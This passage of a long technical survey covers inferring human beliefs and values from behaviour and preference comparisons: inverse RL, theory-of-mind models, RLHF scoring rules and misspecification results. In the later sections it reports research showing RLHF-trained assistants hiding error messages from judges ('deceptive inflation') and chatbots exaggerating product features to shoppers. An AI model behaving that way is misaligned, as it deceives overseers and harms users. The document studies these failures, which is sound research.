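Here p(s) is the person's belief about the state before the record begins, U is their utility function, which serves as the reward function, and α sets how closely their choices follow expected value, like β in the choice formula. The other two, k and Y, describe how the person treats delay. If they discount the future, they divide the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and steps of one day, they prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth about $3.44 today, to $100 in 30 days, worth about $3.23. Such a person will plan to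 wait for the larger sum and change their mind on the thirtieth day. Y records whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether they foresee these changes of mind. Evans and colleagues call people who foresee them Sophisticated and people who don't Naive.

The learner infers all five components together from the recorded actions:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

The person applies Bayes' rule to whatever they see along the way. Evans and colleagues use a prior P(θ) in which each component is independent and uniformly distributed over a limited range.

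In the episode with the closed Noodle Shop, the person takes a long route to the Vegetarian Cafe. The shorter route passes a doughnut shop, so a Sophisticated person who expects to give in there might avoid it. The long route also leads towards the Noodle Shop, so the person may have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for vegetarian food, or they may have just wandered. The model assigns a probability to each of the three explanations.

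Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that the person had accurate knowledge and saw earlier episodes in which the person preferred the Vegetarian Cafe. They gave their highest ratings to explanations about avoiding temptation or giving in to it. In the second, 40 people explained the episode with the Noodle Shop, and 31 explained an episode in which the person passes the doughnut shop and goes in. They wrote their own explanations, with no information about the person's knowledge or tastes. Explanations based on false beliefs or plain preferences ranked above temptation, and the judges and the model agreed on the three leading explanations for each episode. The change fits the idea that people first explain behavior by ignorance unless something rules it out, although the earlier episodes in the first experiment may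 also have had an effect.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the Vegetarian Cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the Vegetarian Cafe, and 54% of the participants agreed. That 54% has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so people may be evenly split. A model without temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues use human judgement as the standard for their algorithm, and say that finding a better standard is a priority.

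### What eight visits to the cafe would teach us

Deriving a person's beliefs from what they have seen comes close to Grandy's principle of humanity. The learner works out what it would believe in the person's place, which in the food-truck model means standing where they stood and seeing what they saw. The method is even closer to Lewis's 1974 principle, because it specifies the inductive method that interpreter and person share, which is a particular prior updated by Bayes' rule. It differs from Grandy's principle mainly because an ideal Bayesian reasons better than we do. The Bayesian learner would expect people to be right about the newborn boys at the small hospital, whereas Grandy's interpreter would expect them to go wrong, since many of us would.

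The closed cafe is a case where this kind of charity works well. Take 20 regulars who have each been to the cafe eight times and always found it open. It has now closed for good, none of them has heard, and on the next evening 17 of them set out. The learner assumes that each began with no idea how often the cafe opens, and so gave every rate from 0 to 1 the same probability. Bayes' rule then gives a simple result known as the *rule of succession*. After n visits, all successful, the probability that the next will succeed is

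p = (n + 1) / (n + 2) = 9/10

If the learner knows that the trip itself is worth w = −1, the observed frequency gives 0.9c − 1 = 1.7, so the remaining value is c = 3. The learner's estimates of the belief and the value are both correct. An assistant with these estimates would offer to have a drink delivered. It would also have a reason to mention the closure, because it can tell that the regulars have not heard about it.

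For a single regular, the same reasoning lowers p to 9/13 after three wasted trips, and the chance that they set out again falls from 85% to 75%.

But 75% looks high for someone who has found the door locked three times running. The rule of succession treats each closed evening as bad luck and leaves out the possibility that the cafe has shut for good. Another regular might have given that possibility a 2% chance before the first wasted trip and otherwise expected the cafe to open nine evenings in ten. After three locked doors, this person's p is about 0.04, and the chance of another trip is 29%. Both regulars have seen the same evidence and applied Bayes' rule correctly. What a person's evidence supports depends on what they thought possible beforehand, so the learner has to guess their prior as well.

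Researchers can avoid guessing by placing a free prior on the belief itself, as Evans and colleagues do. Under their uniform prior, there is a 15% chance that the person is more than 85% sure a shop is open, whether the person ate there yesterday or has never been. The food-truck model also uses a nearly uniform prior for what the student believed before leaving the office. Both models apply the principle of humanity only to what people learn during the record, and require little more than coherence of the beliefs people formed earlier.

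In the cafe example, a free prior makes the learner's estimate of c depend on the upper limit the programmer chooses. The learner can infer from the record that pc = 2.7. If it considers every p from 0 to 1 and every c from 0 to 10 equally likely, then c could be anything from 2.7 to 10, and its average estimate of c is 5.6. If the programmer raises the upper limit to 20, the estimate rises to 8.6 without any new evidence. A learner that counts the eight visits gets 3 in both cases. The free prior is the better choice when the learner knows nothing about the person's past, because the learner then at least reports how uncertain it is.

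### A notice the learner did not see

Now let the cafe email its regulars to announce the closure. All 20 read the message, and the learner has no access to their email. Their p is now 0, so only about 27% of them set out. The learner still derives p = 0.9 from the eight visits and solves

0.9ĉ − 1 = −1

which gives ĉ = 0. It concludes that people who value a drink at 3 have no interest in one, and an assistant that relied on this would never offer to have one delivered. The shared-model assumption would have done better here. A learner that knew of the closure and assumed that everyone else did too would have been right about why the regulars stayed at home, and would have left the value of a drink open.

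Economists treat what they cannot see as noise, as Rawat and Rust describe. That would not help here, because the email makes going less attractive to all of the regulars every evening.

*Inverse rational control*, a method from neuroscience, treats the problem more directly by assuming that an animal reasons correctly from what it observes but may have the wrong idea of how its environment works. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow tested it on a simulated animal that searches for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at fixed rates, and the colour of each box gives an unreliable clue to whether there is food inside. The animal overestimated all of these rates. For example, it expected food to appear in the first box with probability 0.2 at each step, when the true probability was 0.15. After 5,000 steps, the method had roughly recovered both the animal's assumptions about the boxes and its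 dislike of travelling and of pressing the button that opens them.

The method still overestimated both the animal's optimism about finding food and the cost of pressing the button. These errors largely offset each other, so a simulation with the inferred values behaved much like the original animal, just as different combinations of p, c and w fit the same trips to the cafe.

In that study the learner saw every colour that the animal saw. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, drop this assumption, because nobody can record the noise inside an animal's senses. Their method generates many possible sequences of private observations, tracks how well each fits the animal's actions, and averages over them while estimating the animal's rewards and assumptions. They describe the animal as "rational but not optimal".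 The tests again used simulated agents that reasoned as the method assumes. Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, apply inverse rational control to finding such beliefs in behaviour and neural activity together.

The same averaging would help with the email. Suppose a regular stays at home for five evenings in a row and so gets no new evidence about the cafe. The learner's prior gives equal probability to their wanting the drink (c = 3) and not caring for it (c = 0). If the learner's model assumes that they have heard nothing about the closure, the probability that they want the drink falls to 0.04%. If the model allows a 50% chance that they have received some message the learner cannot observe, the probability falls only to 33%. Averaging avoids a confident wrong answer here, but doing it well requires information about what sort of messages people receive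 and how often.

A learner that follows Williamson's principle and maximizes knowledge would handle hidden evidence differently. If the closure notice is on a lamp post along the person's route and the person walks to the cafe anyway, an evidence-based learner estimates how often people read such notices. A knowledge-maximizing learner would favour the interpretation on which the person read the notice, because someone who read it knows that the cafe is closed, whereas someone who missed it has a false belief. It would then have to explain the trip by a liking for walks, which is the mistake that the shared-model assumption leads to. If there is no notice, the principle implies that the regulars knew the cafe was open on their eight visits. It does not determine how confident they are about tonight, and their choices depend on that confidence whether or not it amounts to knowledge.

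### People who update in other ways

Even a learner that sees everything a person has seen can misjudge what the person values if the person does not follow Bayes' rule. After the neighbour's remark about dark windows, a regular who reasoned correctly would give the cafe a 53% chance of being open. One who gives the remark only half its proper weight (using the square root of its likelihood ratio) still thinks there is a 76% chance, and sets out on 78% of such evenings. A learner that assumes correct updating would infer from this that a drink is worth 4.3 to that regular. Another regular might forget about the eight visits and judge by the remark alone, which would lower the probability to 11%. The learner would then infer that a drink is worth 0.6. All of these regulars value the drink at 3, so the learner overestimates its value to stubborn people and underestimates its value to impressionable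 ones.

Wishful thinking causes a related problem. If people who badly want a drink are also more inclined to believe that the cafe is open, a learner that derives p from the evidence alone will overestimate how much they want the drink.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lets the learner represent people whose beliefs depart from what their evidence supports. It divides a person's behaviour into a *recognition policy*, which turns observations into beliefs, and a *decision policy*, which turns beliefs into actions. Most earlier methods allow only the decision policy to be imperfect. In the version the paper develops in detail, the recognition policy can also depart from Bayes' rule, and the learner estimates how biased the person is, for instance towards optimism.

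This makes the evidence less useful. If the learner can choose any recognition policy, it can get from any evidence to any belief, and coherence is again the only requirement. The choice of policy therefore needs a limit, and a reasonable one is Thagard and Nisbett's rule of attributing an error only when there is a supported account of it.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models forgetting, which is an error of that kind. Its simulated person sees an object in a room and then has to walk to whichever end of a T-shaped maze holds a matching one. At each step, the person forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ, then applies Bayes' rule to the sightings that remain. With perfect memory, they look once and go straight to the right place. At θ = 0.4 they linger to collect several sightings, and at θ = 0.7 they sometimes turn back to look again. At θ =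 1 they guess without looking. A learner that assumed perfect memory might infer that a person who keeps going back likes being in the room.

The method estimated θ from the person's movements with an average error of under 0.01 after 100 steps, although early in one run it had difficulty distinguishing θ = 0.4 from θ = 0.6. Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that could give reminders or, for a larger penalty, direct instructions. It rarely intervened with people who had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and relied more on instructions for people who would forget a reminder immediately.

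This partly addresses the case of the person who keeps resetting forgotten passwords. But the people were all simulated, and the algorithm was given their goal, the layout of the task and the type of memory fault, so it had to infer only how severe the fault was.

### Larger problems, and values that depend on beliefs

The food-truck model works on a small grid, and its designers wrote the list of possible beliefs and desires by hand. Two systems from 2025 reduce that work. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that reads a question about someone's mental state, proposes a Bayesian model with the variables that seem relevant, and adjusts the model before inferring the answer. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) presents a planner that infers a person's goal and belief together. It keeps separate probabilities for each object's location, which is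 far more manageable than listing every possible arrangement of the objects. However, a record of somebody's real behaviour doesn't come with correct answers about what the person wants or believes, as test questions about a character do.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, considers what such models could contribute to learning people's values. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. If an AI system already has evidence that Ben hates anchovies, a Bayesian model of his mind will conclude that he probably picked up the wrong can.

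De Font-Reaulx then argues that the same reasoning can run from one value to another. Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she does not want flu and believes that the vaccine will help. A learner that simply assigns a reward to being vaccinated has misunderstood her, and cannot predict what else she would do to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other things they value:

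V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

For the regulars who have not heard that the cafe has closed, the trip itself is worth −1 and its expected impact is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, for a total of 1.7. The learner that inferred that they were keen walkers had assigned the whole 1.7 to the trip itself. Separating the two parts shows that news of the closure would reduce the trip's total value to −1 but leave the value of a drink at 3.

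Separating the two does not settle what an assistant should do before the person learns the truth. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it barely affects their health, and leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke.

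## What learning from comparisons assumes about the judge's beliefs

People can also reveal what they want by judging behaviour. In learning from comparisons, a person, here called the judge, sees two short records of behaviour, called *segments*, and says which is better. Each segment contains the states and actions from a few steps. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the dominant way of fitting language models to human preferences, uses such judgements. In its usual form, it infers a reward function from them and then trains the model to score well on that function.

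The learner gives each segment a score that depends on the unknown reward function, and assumes that the judge's choice between the two is noisily optimal:

P(judge picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give the example of a judge who compares two stretches of a chess game. If the judge cares only about winning, nothing that matters to them has happened in either stretch. Their choice depends on how they expect the game to go from each stretch's last position, so the learner needs an assumption about those expectations.

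### Three ways to score a segment

Most RLHF research has scored a segment by its *partial return*, which is the total reward within it:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)

The judge's expectations play no part in this score, so it applies no principle of charity to them.

*Regret* measures how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best ones available. Its negative is the *cumulative advantage*:

Σ [Q*(sₜ, aₜ) − V*(sₜ)]

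Here Q* is the value of taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards, and V* is the value of behaving optimally from the start. Each term is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The learner calculates both values from its own transition model, so it assumes that the judge has the same model and knows how to act optimally in it. This is agreement-maximizing charity, as strict as the shared-model assumption in learning from demonstrations.

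The *bootstrapped return* adds the judge's own estimate, V, of how much reward will follow the last state, s_T:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

The learner fits V alongside R and does not require V to be accurate. For the future, this is coherence without correspondence.

Suppose the person who wrongly thinks the cafe is open compares two films of a possible evening. In one, they walk to the corner of the cafe's street, where the film stops. In the other, they stay at home. With the same values as before (w = −1, c = 3 and p = 0.9), they prefer the walk 85% of the time. A learner that uses partial return infers that the walk is worth 1.7. A learner that uses regret and correctly models the cafe as closed infers the same value, because in its model no drink follows the walk.

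A learner that uses bootstrapped return infers only that w + V(corner) = 1.7, but further comparisons can separate the two. Suppose the judge compares the same walk with a route to the same corner that is twice as long. Both scores include V(corner), so they differ only by w. The judge picks the longer route 27% of the time, so w = −1 and V(corner) = 2.7. The judge then compares two films from past evenings that both end back at home, one with a drink and one without, and picks the one with the drink 95% of the time, which gives c = 3. If a drink is all they look forward to at the corner, their belief must be p = 2.7/3 = 0.9.

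The learner has now recovered all three numbers, which it could not do by watching the person set out each evening. Marklund and Van Roy explain that their approach relies on segments showing outcomes as well as actions, so that the learner can tell from a choice whether the judge's goals are being met. An assistant with these estimates would again have a reason to mention that the cafe has closed.

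### The case for regret

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret as a model of human preference because partial return ranks some segments in ways that few people would. For example, a segment in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it has a higher partial return than one in which the car escapes with a scrape. Partial return can also rank buying a lottery ticket above not buying one because the ticket happened to win, whereas regret ranks the better decision higher whatever its outcome.

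They also argue that people's choices would be more informative if they were based on regret rather than partial return. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 for every step until it reaches its destination. If it gained 1 per step instead, it would avoid the destination for ever. But this change adds the same amount to the partial return of any two segments of equal length, so a judge who went by partial return would make the same choices in both cases. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour.

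In an experiment on how people choose, volunteers learned a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards in dollars. After people who had misunderstood the task were excluded, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. The regret model predicted these with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

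This is good evidence that people look ahead, though the improvement in prediction is modest. It is much weaker evidence that they look ahead correctly, because the volunteers had just learned and practised the game, and the researchers removed those who had not understood it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognize optimal behaviour, which will be less true where they have less expertise.

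The experiment also gives limited help in choosing between regret and bootstrapped return. When actions have certain results, the terms in the middle of the sum cancel and the cumulative advantage becomes

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ) + V*(s_T) − V*(s₀)

This is a bootstrapped return with accurate expectations, minus the value of the starting state s₀. If the judge's expectations are accurate, the two rules predict the same choice between segments that start in the same state.

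### The grid that wraps around

Marklund and Van Roy use a robot looking for treasure to illustrate what happens when those expectations are wrong. To add some numbers, suppose the robot moves along a row of seven cells. Reaching the treasure in cell 7 gives a reward of 10, and each step gives a reward of -1. The robot starts in cell 2. In segment A it takes one step left, and in segment B it takes two steps right. One judge knows that the row ends in walls. Another believes that it wraps around, so that a robot leaving cell 1 on the left reappears in cell 7.

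| Score | Segment A | Segment B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return, any judge | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| Bootstrapped return, judge who knows about the walls | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 12% |
| Bootstrapped return, judge who thinks the row wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 95% |

If a learner uses regret and models the walls correctly, a reward at the treasure alone cannot account for how often the mistaken judge picks A, so the learner has to infer a large reward at the left edge. A robot trained on that reward would head left from any of the first three cells and then push against the wall, although both judges want it to reach the treasure.

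A learner that uses bootstrapped return can give cell 1 a high V without changing the rewards. It can check this by showing the judge two segments, one in which the robot pushes against the wall once and one in which it pushes twice. Both segments end in cell 1, so V cancels. Even the mistaken judge tends to prefer the single push because it wastes one step instead of two, so the learner infers that pushing has negative reward.

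That depends on the judge scoring what the film shows. Someone who scores each push by what they think it ought to achieve will see nothing wrong with either segment, and bootstrapped return will then put the reward in the wrong place too. Marklund and Van Roy work out which combinations of judge and learner lead to a reward function that matches the judge's goals, given unlimited data and a learner that knows the true transition model:

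| How the judge chooses | Learner uses partial return | Learner uses cumulative advantage | Learner uses bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By cumulative advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By cumulative advantage, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The "yes" for partial return in the second row is surprising because that learner mistakes advantages for rewards, an error examined in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). Marklund and Van Roy prove that when the judge's beliefs are correct, ranking policies by advantages gives the same order as ranking them by the true rewards, so the error does no harm in principle.

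### The alignment theorem

The theorem behind bootstrapped return connects preferences between segments with preferences between lotteries over endless futures, meaning probability distributions over everything that might ever happen. A learner can ask about the segments, but it needs to know the preferences between lotteries, which no judge could compare directly. The theorem assumes two axioms.

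The axiom of *reward representation* requires that some reward function express the judge's preferences between lotteries, so that the judge prefers the lottery with the higher expected total reward as the discount factor approaches 1. The judge must therefore have settled goals that can be expressed as rewards added up over states and actions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether people who compare language models' answers always have stable preferences about them. Without stable preferences, there would be nothing for the reward function to express.

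The axiom of *alignment* requires the judge to imagine what follows every segment using the same policy and transition model, both of which may be wrong. The judge must prefer segment A to segment B exactly when they would prefer the lottery that starts with A and continues as imagined to the one that starts with B. The axiom also requires that no segment has a permanent effect in this imagined future, so the long-run frequency of each state does not depend on where the segment ends.

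If both axioms hold, some pair of functions R and V ranks all segments as the judge does, and in any such pair R also ranks lotteries as the judge does. The proof measures each reward relative to the long-run average that the judge imagines, and V is the expected total of these relative rewards after the segment ends. A mistaken picture of the future changes V and the average, but the average is the same at every step, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not affect which endless future the judge prefers.

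Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated judges, who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One judge believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on all four corners. The learner recovered the same reward function from both judges' choices between three-step segments. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid of 25 cells. Multiplying V by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning considerably, because expectations then influenced each choice more than the rewards within the segments did. Using only pairs of segments that ended in the same state sped up learning.

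The simulated judges chose exactly as the method assumes. Marklund and Van Roy also acknowledge that the judge's rewards must depend on states the learner can observe, and that their judge has a fixed transition model. A person who believed the grid wrapped around would presumably begin to doubt it after watching a robot push against the wall and stay in place. The method cannot represent that doubt, because V can depend only on where a segment ends.

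### Where the charity goes

The alignment axiom requires less of the judge than one consistent picture of the future. A judge who ignores the future, with V = 0 everywhere, can violate the axiom, and Marklund and Van Roy repair this by adding a fictitious state and a fictitious action. They treat the judge as imagining that every segment continues into a state where nothing has any value. The same addition works for any V, because the fictitious action can carry whatever reward the judge's estimate requires. The judge's estimates therefore only have to attach one number to each final state, and need not come from any possible picture of the world.

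But the judge must still be right about what happens in the segment. R comes from how the judge responds to the events shown, so if they misread those events, the learner will attach the reward to the wrong ones. This requirement is close to the version of correspondence that Ludwig thought an interpreter could start from, that people are mostly right about their surroundings. Bootstrapped return allows the judge to be wrong about everything that happens after the segment ends. Assuming that the judge understands the segment is much more reasonable than assuming agreement about the whole transition model, but the assumption fails when the judge cannot see what happened.

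### Judges who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study judges who see only part of an AI system's behaviour, such as a log of the commands it ran. From the observations o, the judge forms a belief B(s | o) about the full sequence of states s. If G(s) is the total reward of that sequence, the judge scores the observations by

Σ B(s | o) G(s)

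with the sum running over every sequence that might have happened. Standard RLHF ignores this step and takes the score as the true value of what the system did. It therefore trains the system to produce whatever looks best to the judge.

Lang and colleagues prove that when the states fully determine the observations, a system trained in this way that falls short of the best behaviour must have at least one of two faults. *Deceptive inflation* means that the judge overestimates the system more than they would the best one, which makes it look better. *Overjustification* means that the system gives up real value to stop the judge from underestimating it, like a student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked last week and leaves no time to plan the coming week.

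In one of their examples, an assistant is installing software and can hide its error messages. A judge who sees no message about a package may think the assistant never tried to install it, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. If the judge is not suspicious enough, the assistant learns to hide errors. In another example, successful installations produce no message by default. A judge who doubts that silence means success teaches the assistant to fill the log with detail the judge would rather not read.

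If the learner knows the judge's beliefs, it can use B to fit G to the choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations based on these examples. Standard RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them, while the learner that used the judge's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. Knowing the beliefs is not always enough, because a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. From the judge's choices, the learner can then infer only an average of how much the judge values the two cases.

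Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of states, as Lang and colleagues recognize. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace sequences with features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, judges watching a video approved of a hand that was only in front of the ball. If λ is how far each feature was really present, ε is how far the judge believed it was, and R is its value to the judge, then

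true value = Σ λR, and the judge's score = Σ εR

with both sums running over the features. The learner fits R using what the judge believed and then applies it to what happened, so the approval goes to grasping the ball. For this to settle the true value of everything the system might do, the judge's beliefs must be varied enough. In particular, any fault that can occur has to be one that the judge sometimes notices.

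To estimate ε, Lang and Forré suggest prompting a large AI model to think about the input as a typical human evaluator would, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model that might have the same blind spots as people. They have not tested either idea. Both would apply the principle of humanity with an AI model in place of the interpreter's own mind. It is an open question whether the internal workings of such a model resemble human thinking closely enough.

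### What judges expect an AI system to do next

A judge's estimate of the future also depends on how well they think the system will behave. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but may be fatal for a clumsy one. The paper's model replaces the optimal behaviour in the regret formula with the behaviour the judge expects from the system after training.

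They tested whether such expectations matter by showing people a video of a self-driving car that drove either well or badly. Everyone then compared pairs of other videos in which the car drove faster or more cautiously. The final analysis included 46 people in each group, and those who had seen the bad driving favoured caution more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and a third group that was not shown the first video did not differ significantly from either.

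In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that training usually went better when judges had accurate expectations of the system. When the system acted at random half the time, judges who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for judges who expected perfection. But when it acted at random only a tenth of the time, judges who expected perfection produced a higher average return, 3.1 compared with 1.5 for judges who knew the true rate.

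*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies regret to language models. Kim and colleagues argue that someone reading half a solution judges it by imagining how it will continue. Their formula compares the best possible continuation with the one expected from the model that wrote the text. This assumes that the judge expects what that model would go on to write, which is rational expectations again. They report consistent gains on tests of mathematical reasoning and human preferences, but these gains do not show that the judges' expectations were accurate.

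An AI system can also change what judges expect. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers. When feedback came right after the conversation, the chatbots learned to exaggerate, for example by telling a customer who needed an 8K television that products without 8K resolution had it. Satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell. Any learner that takes such ratings at face value will conclude that customers got what they wanted when they only believed they would.

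Their remedy is to show the judge a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the customer's needs, before asking for feedback. They trained the chatbots on judgements from another language model and tested two of them in a study with 200 people. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot with standard training and 3.69 for the one trained with simulated outcomes. Once people learned whether their purchases met their needs, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71 respectively. The average benefit was −0.16 after standard training and 0.43 after training with simulated outcomes, on a scale where an unsuitable purchase counts as −1 and the cheapest suitable one as 1.

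This method changes the judge's beliefs instead of inferring them. The simulated outcomes come from an AI model of the world, so the judge ends up agreeing with that model, whether or not it is right. Liang and colleagues accept that the model may contain errors, but they keep its predictions independent of what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

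## How much a wrong assumption about beliefs distorts the inferred values

Suppose a learner assumes that someone gives the cafe an 89% chance of being open, when they really give it 90%. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such a small error about beliefs does not guarantee an equally small error about values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found conditions under which the error about values shrinks along with the error about beliefs. These results are compatible because Skalse and Abate let the person have any reward function, while Hong and colleagues' conditions exclude the cases where a small error about beliefs causes a larger one about values.

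### Why a tiny error can matter

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The person's true reward function R* produces their behaviour through one such function, g, while the learner assumes another, f. Given unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function R̂ for which

f(R̂) = g(R*)

The inferred reward function R̂ would produce the observed behaviour if the learner's assumption were correct. The assumption is *robust* to the error if every such R̂ is equivalent to the true reward function R*. Skalse and Abate count two reward functions as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order.

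Noisily optimal choice is robust to errors about noise. A wrong β does not change how the learner ranks policies. The learner also identifies the optimal policies correctly under any form of noise that leaves the best action in each state the most likely. But a false belief can make a worse action the most likely, as it does for the person who walks to the closed cafe on 85% of evenings.

Skalse and Abate prove that an IRL algorithm can guarantee the right optimal policies only if its transition model exactly matches the one behind the person's choices. The theorem covers every behavioural model in which moving reward between an action's possible results doesn't change the person's behaviour if the action's expected reward stays the same. These models include perfect optimality, noisily optimal choice and the maximum-entropy methods.

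In the cafe example, a trip is worth w + c with a drink and w without one, and only its expected value, pc + w, affects the person's choice. Raising c by 10 and lowering w by 10p therefore leaves their behaviour exactly as it was. But the two changes cancel only at that value of p. At another probability q, the trip is worth

qc + w = (pc + w) + (q − p)c

The last term can be any size, however close q is to p, because c can take any value. The table shows what the trip would be worth at other probabilities to each of four people who all think the chance of a drink is 0.9.

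| Value of a drink, c | Value of the trip, w | Worth of going at 0.9 | At 0.89 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 1.7 | 1.67 | −1 |
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| −10 | 10.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 10.7 |
| 300 | −268.3 | 1.7 | −1.3 | −268.3 |

All four set out on 85% of evenings. A learner that puts the chance at 0.89 concludes that going is worth 1.7 to each of them at that probability. That value is nearly right for the first three, but for the person with c = 300, a drop of one percentage point in the chance makes the trip not worth taking. Nobody values a coffee that much, though someone might value a scarce medicine enough to make an exhausting journey for it. If the learner puts the chance at 0, c has no effect on its inference, and it infers that all four enjoy the walk. Its estimate of w is then wrong by 2.7 for the ordinary customer and by 270 for the person with c = 300.

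Under the theorem, the learner fails if it gets even one possible person wrong, and the theorem does not measure how wrong the learner is. Skalse and Abate presumed that similar transition models would lead to similar optimal policies. They also noted that the result might not hold if the learner could rule out some reward functions in advance.

### Measuring the error

A year later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no standard with a distance between reward functions. To calculate it, Skalse and Abate first remove differences that never affect how policies rank, then scale both functions to the same size. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a reward function picked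 at random would usually be about that far from the correct one.

For the same broad class of behavioural models, they prove that any error in the transition model, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, even if the only mistake is a wrong probability for a single action in a single state. The same is true of any error in the discount factor γ, which programmers often choose somewhat arbitrarily.

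They illustrate this with a grid on which an agent can move in four directions. On a slippery version, an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 for any move with a rightward component. A second person gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either rightward diagonal, which also averages 1. If both have the opposite rewards for leftward moves, they behave identically as long as they believe the grid is slippery. On a grid where every move goes as intended, the first would always go right and the second always left. A learner that assumes the person expects no slipping cannot tell them apart.

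These are worst cases, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, and a learner could fail their test while being nearly right about most people. In the cafe example, a small error in p changes whether the trip is worth taking only when the expected gain and the downside nearly cancel, so the choice may matter very little. Take someone with c = 3 and w = −2.683, for whom the trip is worth 0.017 at a probability of 0.9 and −0.013 at 0.89. A learner that is wrong by that one percentage point ranks going and staying in the wrong order, which puts the distance at its maximum of 1 because there are only two options. But this person sets out on 50.4% of evenings, and a trip taken on the learner's advice would leave them only 0.013 worse off.

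A prior P(R) that gives little probability to huge and finely balanced rewards would remove many of the remaining cases. Such a prior uses charity about desires to compensate for errors about beliefs. It has limits, because people face finely balanced choices with a great deal at stake, such as whether to have a risky operation. A learner that slightly misjudges what a patient believes the chance of success to be could be wrong about whether the patient would want the operation at the true odds.

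### Conditions that keep the error small

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a behavioural model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the policy the learner assumes. This is a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another, and it is zero when the two match.

Hong and colleagues first show that, for any problem with continuous actions and any record of behaviour, they can construct a person whose policy is almost exactly what the learner assumes but whose values the learner gets badly wrong. In their example, someone chooses a number between 0 and 1 and gets more reward for numbers near 0, but greatly overrates a tiny region around 1. If the record contains only one choice, and that choice is 1, the learner infers that the person wants high numbers. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the overrated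 region has to coincide with the actions in the record.

Their positive result requires the data to single out one value of the unknown reward parameter θ and the policies to be *strongly log-concave*. This second condition means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount m. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as θ rises cannot become more likely again as θ rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues also give a small navigation problem that violates log-concavity, in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

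If both conditions hold, then

expected (θ̂ − θ*)² ≤ (2/m) × divergence

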